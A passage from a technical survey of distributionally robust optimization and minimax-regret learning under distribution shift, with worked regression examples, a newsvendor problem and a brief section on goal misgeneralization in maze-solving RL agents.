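f_k(w) = (wᵏ − kw + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

For k = 2, this is (w − 1)²/2, which gives half of the χ² divergence. The ratios 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first hospital example give a divergence of 0.15. A ball of that radius also contains targets where a type of patient that makes up 0.1% of the source is about 18 times as common. A cap of 2 on the ratios would exclude those targets.

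Duchi and Namkoong let the weights depend on the output as well as the input, so their formulas use the loss ℓ of each individual case. For k > 1, the worst-case risk is

min over η of { c · (E_S[(ℓ − η)₊^q])^(1/q) + η }, where q = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k)

The derivation starts as it did for CVaR, with E_S[wℓ] ≤ η + E_S[w(ℓ − η)₊]. The limit on the divergence means E_S[wᵏ] is at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by separate averages of powers, then gives the expression in braces as an upper bound. Duchi and Namkoong show that the bound is exact at the best η.

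Cases with a loss below η have no effect on this objective. Above η, the adversary weights each case in proportion to (ℓ − η)₊ raised to the power q − 1, so larger losses get more weight. For k = 2 the weights grow linearly with the loss, and for k closer to 1 they concentrate more sharply on the largest losses. As k goes to infinity, q falls to 1 and the formula becomes CVaR, which weights all cases above η equally.

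Suppose a source has four equally common cases, with losses of 1, 1, 2 and 8:

| Ambiguity set | Weights on the four cases | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Ratio at most 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 5 |
| k = 2 ball with ρ = 0.17 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 2 | 4.7 |

In the last row η is −2, below every loss, so all four cases still count. The risk there equals the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses, so a small ball of this kind penalizes models whose losses are uneven. As ρ increases, η rises and the cases with the smallest losses stop counting.

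Duchi and Namkoong tested this on simulated data with five normally distributed inputs. The coefficient of the first input was larger by 1 whenever that input exceeded its 95th percentile, so a linear model was wrong for one case in twenty. With 2,000 training examples, a larger ρ lowered the 90th percentile of the loss but slightly raised the average.

They leave open how to choose f and ρ. One of their heuristics sorts the training examples by outcome into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each, and fits the model with many settings of k and ρ. It then keeps the setting with the lowest worst-group loss on the held-out examples. This uses variation within the source as a stand-in for variation between targets, though the two may differ. The formal guarantee still covers only the ball defined by the chosen settings.

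### Shifts of inputs and shifts of outcomes

The adversary can do more when the weights may depend on the output y as well as the input x. If they depend only on x, the adversary can make patients with two failing organs more common but cannot give extra weight to the ones among them who stayed longest. If they depend on both, the adversary can also give more weight to patients whose stays happened to be far from the average for their x.

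Suppose the linear model is correct and the scatter around it is normal with variance 1. The true line then has a risk of 1 under every shift of the inputs. Under joint shifts of inputs and outputs with a ratio of at most 2, its worst-case risk is 1.86, the average over the half of patients with the largest squared errors. With a ratio of at most 10, its worst-case risk is 4.4, more than four times the risk under input shifts alone, even though no better line exists.

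Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, show that joint shifts can also distort the fit. In their example, the average output is |x| and the model is a line through the origin, θx. Inputs are positive in 85% of cases and negative in the rest, and only the outputs for positive inputs are noisy. Source-only training with absolute loss gives θ = 1, which fits the positive side as well as possible. The average loss is about 0.8 on the positive side, all from noise, and 1 on the negative side, where the line slopes the wrong way.

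An adversary who can select individual cases mostly picks noisy points on the positive side, so training against it does little to improve the fit on the negative side. An adversary who can only select inputs compares expected losses, which average out the noise. In the CVaR formula, the only difference is whether (·)₊ applies to the expected loss r(x) or to the individual loss ℓ. The joint version, which uses ℓ, is never smaller, so it is a valid but usually loose upper bound on the worst-case risk under input shifts.

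The input-only version is difficult to use because r(x) is an average over many cases with the same x, and a hospital may have only one patient with a given set of measurements. Where several people label the same item, as in some language datasets, the learner can estimate r(x) directly. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that r(x) changes smoothly with x, so the learner can use similar cases to estimate it.

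Joint shifts are appropriate when the relation between input and output may change. For example, if x omits whether a patient was an emergency admission, a hospital with more emergencies can have longer stays than the source at every x. A joint set can include that hospital if the source has some emergency patients at each x, but an input-only set cannot.

DRO does not always change which line is best, even with joint shifts. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the linear model is correct, and the scatter at each x is symmetric with a single peak, the true line minimizes the worst-case risk for every f-divergence ball, because moving the line away from the true average can only make large errors more likely. This extends the earlier result that a correct model needs no reweighting. However, the robust estimate of the line may vary more from sample to sample.

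### Penalized regression as a worst-case problem

All the sets so far reweight cases that the source already contains, whereas a Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move those cases. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand, with the Wasserstein distance as the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove that a familiar form of penalized regression solves a DRO problem of this kind. Suppose the adversary may move the inputs of each training example by a vector Δᵢ but must leave its output alone. The root mean square of the distances ‖Δᵢ‖ may not exceed δ. Moving example i changes its residual by βᵀΔᵢ, which is at most ‖Δᵢ‖ times ‖β‖\*, a matching measure of the size of the weights. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum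 of the root mean squares, so

worst-case risk = ( √(mean squared residual) + δ‖β‖\* )²

The adversary reaches this bound by moving each example in proportion to its residual, so the worst-fitted examples move furthest. If ‖Δᵢ‖ is the largest change in any one input, then ‖β‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. Minimizing the expression then gives the square-root lasso, a regression method whose penalty tends to set some weights to exactly zero. The strength of the penalty is the radius δ. (In Blanchet and colleagues' notation it is √δ, because they measure squared distances.)

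Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect this to a second method. If no single example may move by more than δ, the worst-case risk is

(1/n) Σ ( |yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ| + δ‖β‖\* )²

This is the objective of adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately perturbed inputs. Stefansson and colleagues treat the two methods as the ends of a family whose members differ in how unevenly the adversary may spread the movement over the examples.

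Penalized regression may not protect against a new mix of patients, as the hospital example shows. With unlimited source data and δ = 0.2, the penalty lowers the slope from 3 to about 2.3, away from the target's best slope of 4. The penalized line's risk at the target is 5.7, compared with 4.4 for the unpenalized line.

The target is outside the ball at every radius, so this example does not contradict the guarantee. The adversary cannot change outputs, so every distribution in the ball has the source's average stay of 4.4 days, while the target's average is 5.8. Moving an input while keeping its output fixed also violates the covariate shift assumption. This kind of change better describes two hospitals whose equipment records the same patient differently.

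Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues, in *The Distributionally Robust Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, show that the same penalized fits are also robust over a larger set. Their distance compares two distributions only through the prediction errors that linear predictors make on them, and it lets outputs move as well. For squared loss, the worst-case risk is

( √(mean squared residual) + δ(1 + penalty) )²

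The added δ does not depend on β, so the best β is the same as before. The ball can now include the hospital target, but δ must be at least 1.4 because the average stays differ by 1.4 days. At that radius, the penalized fit is a flat line that predicts 4.4 days for everyone, and its risk at the target is 14.7. A ball wide enough to include this shift also includes so many others that the guarantee has little practical value.

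The usual way of choosing the penalty accounts for sampling error, not for a shift between source and target. Blanchet and colleagues pick the smallest radius for which, with a chosen level of confidence, the true weights are the best fit under some distribution in the ball. That radius shrinks as the source sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong make the same distinction for f-divergence balls, where a shrinking radius is right for doing well on the source, but protecting against a shift requires a radius that stays fixed however much source data there is.

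### Named groups

If the source data come with labels, such as the hospital or the patient's age group, the ambiguity set can be the list of m group distributions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, develop algorithms for this case and write the problem as

min over f, max over q of Σ qᵢRᵢ(f)

where Rᵢ is the risk on group i and the weights qᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. An algorithm can alternate between the two players. It adjusts f to lower the weighted risk, then raises the weights of the groups on which f is doing badly. With the two patient mixes from the hospital example as groups, the weights settle at one half each and the line at 1.6 + 3.5x.

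A single unusual group can determine the whole fit, since only the largest risk counts. Zhang and colleagues therefore also study the average of the k largest group risks, which depends less on one outlier but no longer bounds each group's risk individually.

A learner can sometimes minimize the worst-group risk without knowing which group each case belongs to. Duchi and Namkoong consider a mixture of groups that each follow their own linear model, with normally distributed inputs and noise. As α shrinks toward zero, the CVaR solution approaches the line with the smallest worst-group risk. This result depends on the normal distributions and on unlimited data, because a tiny α leaves few cases to learn from.

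### An adversary with a fixed list of weights

Wen and colleagues limit the adversary to combinations of a fixed list of weighting functions:

w(x) = Σ αⱼkⱼ(x), with 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ B and an average weight of 1 over the training data

Each kⱼ can be an indicator for a group, such as one sex or age range, or a bell-shaped bump centered on a training example. Narrow bumps let the adversary single out small regions of the input space, while wide ones allow only gradual changes. The developer can use these choices to express a belief such as "the age distribution may change, but not abruptly."

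Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. With the model fixed, find the weights that maximize its average loss. Both the loss and the constraints are linear in the α's, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
2. With those weights fixed, move the model a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted loss.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the worst-case loss is convex too, because it is a maximum of convex functions. With suitable step sizes, the procedure approaches the best robust model.

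In the hospital example, let the weighting functions be indicators for zero, one and two failing organs, with B = 2. The source-only line 2 + 3x has expected losses of 2, 5 and 5 on these three groups of patients. One solution to the linear program gives the groups weights of 0, 1.5 and 2. The next step lowers the intercept and raises the slope. The procedure ends near 1.25 + 3.5x, which misses each group's average by 1.75 days and has a risk of 4.06 on any mix of these patients.

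If the learner has a sample of target inputs, Wen and colleagues also require the weighted source inputs to match that sample in chosen averages. The adversary can then choose only weights that meet this requirement. They call this version robust covariate shift adjustment. It lies between importance weighting, which uses one set of weights, and DRO with no target data.

### Testing whether reweighting could help

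Wen and colleagues used the same computation in a test on ten real datasets, comparing the worst-case loss of the source-only model with that of the robust model. Under their Theorem 4, the two losses are equal with unlimited data if some model in the class is best under every reweighting in the set.

If the source-trained model's worst-case risk is higher than the minimax risk, reweighting would help for at least some targets. These two risks are 5 and 4.06 in the hospital example, and 1/36 and 1/64 for x² with all distributions on [0, 1]. They are equal if the true function is linear.

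With a finite sample, the learner estimates the two losses by cross-validation and compares them with a t-test. Wen and colleagues prove that the estimated worst-case loss of any fixed model converges to its true value as the sample grows. They tried the test on 500 simulated points with inputs between −1.5 and 2. The two losses stayed close when the true function was linear, however narrow the bumps were, but a clear gap appeared when it was the cubic x³ − x + 1, even with bumps of moderate width.

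Reweighting can help even when source-only training has the same worst-case loss as the minimax solution. Suppose the true function is x² and the source has a quarter of its inputs at 0, half at 1/2 and a quarter at 1. Source-only training already returns the minimax line x − 1/8, so the two worst-case losses are equal. But if the target contains only the inputs 1/2 and 1, the line 1.5x − 0.5 fits it perfectly, and reweighting would find that line. Wen and colleagues regard such coincidences as contrived and never encountered one in their experiments.

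On real data, the test predicted fairly well where reweighting would help. It had flagged the linear model on two datasets, liver disorders and car fuel consumption. When Wen and colleagues trained and tested on different populations, importance weighting and their own method both lowered the test loss on those two. The fuel data came from three cities, so they contained a natural shift. For the liver data, the researchers created a shift by keeping test cases that a robust model found hard, which favors methods that correct for a shift.

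On the other datasets, including the cancer survival data, reweighting brought no significant improvement and sometimes increased the loss. This was true of the cancer data even when the training and test patients differed strongly in sex or disease stage. A developer could therefore run the test before collecting any target data and use the result to decide whether to reweight, choose a more flexible model, or keep the source-only fit.

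## Minimizing the worst-case regret instead of the worst-case risk

Under squared loss, the risk of a line at a target is the sum of the scatter in the outcomes, the model error of the best line for that target, and the regret. The learner's choice of line affects only the regret. DRO compares targets by their total risk, so a target with very noisy outcomes can determine the fit even if changing the line barely lowers its risk. Minimax regret compares targets by the regret alone:

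min over predictors f, max over targets P in a set 𝒫 : Regret_P(f)

### How a noisy target takes over the fit

In the hospital example with two possible mixes of patients, suppose the stays of patients with two failing organs have a variance of 9 around their average instead of 1. The target has twice as many of these patients as the source, so the extra noise adds 3.2 to every line's risk on the target and 1.6 on the source.

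| Line | Source risk | Target risk | Source regret | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3x | 5.40 | 7.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.6 + 3.5x | 5.54 | 7.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 + 4x | 6.00 | 7.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

DRO now picks 1 + 4x, the best line for the target. Compared with 1.6 + 3.5x, this lowers the target risk by 0.14 and raises the source risk by 0.46. Minimax regret picks 1.6 + 3.5x at any noise level. DRO picked the same line earlier only because the two mixes were then equally hard to predict. Once the variance for two failing organs reaches 4, the source has no influence on DRO's choice.

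Model error that no line can avoid has the same effect as noise. Suppose the true function is x² with no noise, and the target inputs are uniform on either [0, 1] or [0.9, 1]. Every line has an error of at least about 0.0056 on the wide interval, while some line fits the narrow one almost perfectly.

| Method | Line | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [0.9, 1] | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | x − 0.167 | 0.0056 | 0.0151 | 0.0151 |
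| DRO | 1.07x − 0.19 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| Minimax regret | 1.13x − 0.21 | 0.0075 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

DRO stops improving the fit on the narrow interval once the error there equals the error on the wide interval. Minimax regret has a slightly larger error on the wide interval than DRO, but its error on the narrow interval is two thirds lower.

### Agarwal and Zhang's example

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the objection with two distributions of a number z. Under P₁, z is always 0.1. Under P₂, z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. The learner has to estimate the mean under squared loss and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6.

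The estimate 0.3 misses both means by 0.2. The estimate 0.6 misses them by 0.5 and 0.1. Squaring the misses, and adding the variance of 0.25 under P₂, gives the risks:

| Estimate | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst risk | Regret under P₁ | Regret under P₂ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

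DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst-case risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Almost all of that risk is the variance of a coin flip, which no estimate can reduce. Minimax regret chooses 0.3 because its worst-case regret is a seventh of that for 0.6.

DRO has the same problem when the learner can answer with any number instead of choosing between two answers. It would choose 0.5, the mean of the noisy distribution, with a regret of 0.16 under P₁. Minimax regret would still choose 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 under both distributions.

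If V is the smallest possible worst-case regret, the minimax-regret predictor's risk on each target is at most V above the best achievable risk for that target. DRO instead gives a single risk bound for all targets, set by the hardest one. The regret bound V, like DRO's risk bound, also holds for mixtures of the targets, because the regret on a mixture is never larger than the average of the regrets on its parts. Low regret does not guarantee accurate predictions, so a doctor deciding whether to rely on a model at all needs to know its risk. Regret is more useful for choosing between models.

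### A case where DRO chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favors DRO. The learner chooses among three models, and again there are two distributions.

| Model | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks B and DRO picks C. Model C is only 0.01 worse than B under P₁ and 0.5 better under P₂, so Agarwal and Zhang consider C arguably the right choice.

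Model A causes this problem because its perfect score under P₁ gives B and C large regrets there, which obscure how much better C does under P₂. Without A in the class, the worst regrets are 0.5 for B and 0.01 for C, so minimax regret picks C too. The choice between two models can therefore depend on another model that neither method would select. Agarwal and Zhang expect such cases in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting. A benchmark fitted to a small or unusual group is especially suspect.

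### Regret as distance from the truth

Squared loss gives regret a simple meaning. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, argue that a learner should care about the distance to the true regression function μ at each target, since predicting outcomes is only a means of finding μ. The scatter adds the same amount to the risk of every predictor at a given target, so it cancels from the regret:

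Regret_P(f) = E_P[(f(x) − μ(x))²] − E_P[(f_P(x) − μ(x))²]

Here f_P is the best model in the class for P. If the model is correct, the last term is zero and minimax regret minimizes the worst-case distance to the truth. If the model is wrong, minimax regret minimizes the worst-case excess over the smallest distance achievable within the class.

Hastings and colleagues use this to build a cheaper objective. For any competing predictor g, let h = g − f. Then

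(y − f)² − (y − g)² = 2(y − f)h − h²

The left side is how much worse f does than g on one example. Averaging this difference over a target and maximizing over g gives the regret, so an adversary who chooses both a target and a correction h can play the game without first fitting a separate model for every target. In theory, each target still needs its own adversary. For neural networks, the researchers simplify the objective to avoid much of that work, and in their experiments on face images the simplified version ran faster than minimax regret with comparable accuracy.

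### Learning from a finite sample

Agarwal and Zhang assume a finite list of possible targets, each a reweighting of the source with density ratio at most C. The learner estimates each target's risks from weighted source data and minimizes the largest estimated regret. For bounded losses that do not change too sharply with the prediction, the learned model's worst-case regret exceeds V by at most order C/√n.

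For squared loss and a convex class, such as linear models with bounded predictions, they prove a sharper bound. With high probability, the regret at every target on the list is at most

V + O( √(V·C·k/n) + C·k/n )

where k grows with the complexity of the model class and the logarithm of the number of targets. If one model is best at every target, V is zero and the bound shrinks as 1/n. A wrong linear model usually has a positive V, and the square-root term then dominates in large samples. The worst-case regret still approaches V, but at the slower rate of 1/√n.

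DRO can converge slowly even under these favorable conditions. Agarwal and Zhang construct a problem with two targets and C = 2 in which DRO's worst-case risk exceeds the smallest possible value by at least order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. A risk estimate contains all the noise in the outcomes, whereas much of that noise cancels in a regret estimate because it compares two models on the same examples.

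The bound above treats every target as if its density ratio were as large as C. Agarwal and Zhang therefore propose dividing each target's regret by that target's largest density ratio before taking the maximum. Targets close to the source then get a tighter guarantee, while distant ones may have more regret. If one model is best for every target, the regret at each target shrinks at a rate set by that target's ratio.

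To compute the fit, the learner first finds the best weighted fit for each target and records its risk. It then alternates between fitting a model and reweighting the targets, as in DRO with named groups, but raises the weights of targets with high regret instead of high risk. The average of the fitted models approaches the minimax-regret solution. Agarwal and Zhang need about n² rounds to match the statistical error, which takes a lot of computation because every round requires a complete fit.

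*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that avoids the repeated fits. In every round, it draws one new example from each of m distributions and uses it to update both a separate model for that distribution and the shared model. The separate models provide running estimates of the smallest achievable risks. These estimates are too high at first, but they improve fast enough that after t rounds the error is of order √(log m / t), up to logarithmic factors in t, which is nearly the best possible rate. When some distributions have more data than others, a weighted version lets the better-sampled ones converge faster.

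The price is m extra models. If that is too many, Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the risk of one shared reference model instead, for example the model with the smallest average risk over all the distributions. This particular reference has a drawback. No model in the class has a smaller average risk, so none can improve on the reference for every distribution at once, and the reference itself already solves the simplified problem. The shortcut only adds something if the reference comes from elsewhere. (Maximin effects, a method for several training environments, use the constant prediction zero.)

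### Regret over a Wasserstein ball

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) minimizes the worst-case regret over a Wasserstein ball. Its main example is a seller deciding how many newspapers to order, the kind of problem Scarf studied. Each newspaper costs 0.1 and sells for 2. Demand at the source is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the ball has radius 10.

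| Method | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Highest expected profit in the ball | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

DRO optimizes for low demand and orders less than source-only training. This raises the lowest expected profit by only 0.21 but increases the worst regret from 6.04 to 8.79. An unsold paper loses 0.1, while a missed sale forgoes a profit of 1.9, so minimax regret orders more. Its order balances the worst low-demand case against the worst high-demand case. As the radius grows, the DRO order in this problem falls whatever the prices, while the minimax-regret order can rise or fall. It falls when papers are expensive enough.

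Fiechtner and Blanchet do not recommend minimax regret for every problem. If the loss is smooth and the source has a single best decision, source-only training is close to regret-optimal for small shifts. At a small radius δ, the regret-optimal decision differs from the source-only one by much less than δ, while the DRO decision typically differs from it by an amount proportional to δ. Source-only training is exactly regret-optimal at every radius if the loss is quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity together, as when estimating a mean under squared loss. Linear regression does not meet this condition because its loss contains the squared product of a weight and an uncertain input.

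The result changes when several models fit the source equally well. Fiechtner and Blanchet analyze least squares with weights confined to a ball around zero and inputs that do not vary in some direction. As the radius shrinks, minimax regret selects the center of the set of best fits, which has the smallest norm. In the earlier example where all emergency patients arrived by ambulance, it would choose 2 + 1.5·(emergency) + 1.5·(ambulance), halfway between the two explanations.

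Worst-case regret can be much harder to compute than worst-case risk. For losses that are the largest of several linear functions, such as the newspaper seller's, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that evaluating the regret is NP-hard in general, although DRO remains tractable. They approximate the regret with a convex program, which stayed close to the exact answer wherever they could compute both. The single-product newspaper problem, however, has enough structure to be solved exactly and efficiently.

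### Linear regression with many outputs

Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, work out how much DRO and minimax regret differ for least squares. They predict m outputs Y from p inputs X as AX, where A is a matrix, and the loss is the squared length of AX − Y. The source and target may differ by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, which here is a radius rather than the uniform model error. The adversary may move both inputs and outputs, so the shift need not be a covariate shift.

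The difficulty of a problem depends on a condition number κ. When ε is small, the smallest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is about κε², where

κ = 1 + λ_max( AAᵀ + Σ_E / λ_min(Σ_X) )

Here A is the best linear fit, Σ_X and Σ_E are the second-moment matrices of the inputs and residuals, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The 1 comes from moving the outputs, and the rest comes from moving the inputs. A problem is therefore hard if the weights are large, or if the residuals are large compared with how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.

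The residuals include model error as well as scatter, so a wrong model raises κ. In the original hospital example, measure x and y from their source averages so that the line needs no intercept. The slope is 3, the variance of x is 0.56 and the mean squared residual is 3.8, which gives

κ = 1 + 9 + 3.8/0.56 ≈ 16.8

Without the model error of 2.8, κ would be about 11.8. A shift of ε = 0.1 could cause a regret of about 0.17 with the model error and about 0.12 without it.

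For small shifts, where ε² is at most λ_min(Σ_X)/16, source-only training, DRO and minimax regret all achieve regret of order κε². For larger shifts, their regrets differ. The table shows the largest regret of each method over all problems with condition number at most κ, for κ ≥ 2 and up to constant factors.

| Method | What it minimizes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | Source risk | Unbounded |
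| DRO | Largest risk in the ball | (√min(p, m)·κ + √(mκ))·ε² |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret in the ball | κε² |
| Spectral-norm regularization | Source risk + ε²‖A‖² | κε² |

Spectral-norm regularization is a new method from Nietert and Kuhn. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch an input vector. No method can guarantee a regret of smaller order than κε², so both methods whose entry is κε² are optimal up to a constant factor.

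An example shows why the regret of source-only training is unbounded. At the target, each input has standard deviation ε/2 and every output is zero, so the correct weights are zero and κ is 1. To create the source data, the adversary multiplies the first input by a small factor s and sets the first output to that input's original value. This source is within distance ε of the target, but least squares gives the first input a weight of 1/s. The regret at the target is then ε²/(4s²), which is 25ε² for s = 0.1 and 2,500ε² for s = 0.01.

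DRO fails less severely, and noise is again the reason. In one of Nietert and Kuhn's test problems, each output at the target equals the matching input, with added noise of variance 1 in every output except the first. The adversary shrinks the first input by a factor of m^(1/4), and ε is 1. With 200 inputs and 200 outputs, the first input falls to 27% of its size, and their formulas give these results for unlimited data:

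| Method | Weight on the first input | Weight on the other inputs | Regret at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source-only | 3.76 | 1 | 7.6 |
| DRO | 3.76 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Spectral-norm regularization | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

In DRO's worst case, the adversary uses its whole budget on the 199 noisy outputs. The inflated weight on the first input fits the first output perfectly at the source, so it doesn't increase DRO's worst-case risk. The noise adds 199 to every predictor's target risk, so it doesn't affect regret, but it still causes DRO to select a poor predictor. In simulations with finite samples, DRO's regret grew as the square root of the dimension, while regret did not grow for the minimax-regret and spectral-norm-regularized predictors.

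With a single output, DRO attains the optimal order κε² for every ε. The same holds with many outputs if most of the residual variation lies in a few directions, meaning that the effective rank of Σ_E (its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue) is small. The large gap between DRO and minimax regret therefore does not arise when predicting only a patient's length of stay, although the constants may still differ. With one output, ‖A‖ is also just the length of the weight vector, so spectral-norm regularization is ridge regression with penalty ε².

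These guarantees can be very loose when the mix of patients changes. Between the two hospitals, the average stay differs by 1.4 days and the average number of failing organs by 0.4, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.46. At that radius κε² is more than 35, but the actual regret of source-only training is 0.6. A bound based on the density ratio suits this kind of shift much better.

Minimax regret is practical to compute here, unlike in the hard cases of Fiechtner and Blanchet. Nietert and Kuhn rewrite it exactly as a convex problem. Spectral-norm regularization is simpler still, and a standard accelerated method solves it to accuracy a in order 1/√a steps. With a finite sample, both keep a regret of order κε² if the inputs and residuals have light tails and n is at least of order

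(p + m)(1 + Tr(Σ_E)/ε²)

All the robust methods need a value for the radius ε. When Nietert and Kuhn varied this value in their simulation, spectral-norm regularization did best below the true radius, and minimax regret did best for most larger values. When the value was much too large, source-only training did better than all the robust methods.

They also tested the methods on real data, predicting the hourly bytes sent by up to 268 Czech institutions from packet counts. They created the shift by halving one institution's packet counts in the training data. Minimax regret and spectral-norm regularization again had lower regret than the other methods as the number of outputs grew, but by a smaller margin than in the simulations.

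### Regret and goal misgeneralization

Worst-case regret also applies in reinforcement learning, where an agent uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so going to that corner earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere after deployment, the mouse may still navigate skillfully to the corner and miss the cheese.

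Going to the corner is a proxy goal. A layout, or level, is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C of the true reward there. These levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy within a tolerance t of the best value of its objective.

Standard training maximizes the average reward. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on a share α of the levels, so if α is at most t, training may stop at that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that some such policy then earns a true reward at deployment more than βC below the best possible. The theorem shows that this failure can happen but does not give its probability.

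Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on distinguishing levels, even if those levels are rare in training, so the adversary picks them. Any policy within t of the smallest worst-case regret is therefore within t of the best reward at deployment, for every mix of levels.

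The proof assumes that the policy observes the whole level, which is much like assuming that the model is correct. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound also includes the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Linear regression with a wrong model resembles this case.

Maximizing the worst-case reward, which corresponds to DRO, can still produce goal misgeneralization when no policy can earn much reward in some levels. For example, if a wall blocks the cheese in one maze, every policy earns nothing there, so good and bad policies have the same worst-case reward. The regret in that maze is zero, so a regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

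The researchers tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In the first, the cheese was in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, which was the proxy. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

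Standard training needed about 10% of the training levels to be distinguishing levels to generalize correctly in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. In the corner maze, all of these methods generalized correctly at 1%, and some at lower shares. The strongest version also edited levels at random and used the exact best reward for each level, computed by a separate algorithm. It was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested.

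In practice, the best achievable reward is usually unknown. When the researchers replaced the exact value with the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level, the same level-editing method did worse than standard training in the key maze. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low, and the adversary neglected these levels even though they were the ones that mattered. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for minimax excess risk also has to estimate the best achievable value, but it assumes convexity, which limits the error in a way that isn't guaranteed for neural network policies.

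The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none in training, the methods could succeed only if the random edits created some. The theory assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels. If the designer specified it carelessly there, minimax regret would concentrate training on the levels where the reward is least reliable.

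## A regression rule that needs no list of targets

Disagreement-based regression, which Amortila and colleagues introduced, doesn't require the learner to describe the possible targets in advance, as minimax risk and minimax regret do. It assumes covariate shift, a density ratio of at most some C, and a function f̄ in the class that stays within ε of the true regression function μ at every input. The learner needs a rough value for ε but doesn't need to know C, and it uses no target data. With unlimited source data, its target error is at most 17ε², however large C is.

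### Building the objective

In the two-function construction, least squares selects the uneven function over the constant one because a small advantage on 96% of the source inputs outweighs a large disadvantage on the other 4%. Disagreement-based regression does not count such small advantages.

Ideally, the learner would score a candidate f only at inputs where f is at least as far from the truth as f̄ is. A bad function could then never offset its large errors by being more accurate than f̄ elsewhere. But the learner knows neither μ nor f̄, so Amortila and colleagues find a substitute for each.

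The rule avoids using μ by counting the inputs where f and f̄ differ by at least a threshold τ, with τ ≥ 2ε. Since f̄ is within ε of the truth, f is off by at least τ − ε ≥ ε at these inputs. At the other inputs, f is off by less than τ + ε, so ignoring them does limited harm.

To avoid using f̄, they compare f with every rival g in the class, since one of the rivals must be f̄. The comparison is

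D̂(f, g) = (1/n) Σ [ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² ], summed over the examples with |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ

It is positive if g predicts better than f where the two disagree. The learner returns the candidate whose worst comparison is best:

f̂ = the f that minimizes max over g of D̂(f, g)

Subtracting the rival's loss makes this a form of regret, as in Agarwal and Zhang's method. Without the subtraction, a candidate's score would depend on how many inputs each comparison includes and how noisy their outputs are. If τ were zero, every input would be included and the rule would reduce to ordinary least squares.

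### Two worked examples

In the two-function construction, take τ = 0.3, which is 3ε. The functions differ by 0.39 on the 4% region and by 0.1 elsewhere, so only the 4% region counts in the comparison. The squared errors there are 0.2401 for the uneven function and 0.01 for the constant one. With unlimited data, the uneven function's error in the comparison is therefore higher by 0.04 × (0.2401 − 0.01) = 0.0092.

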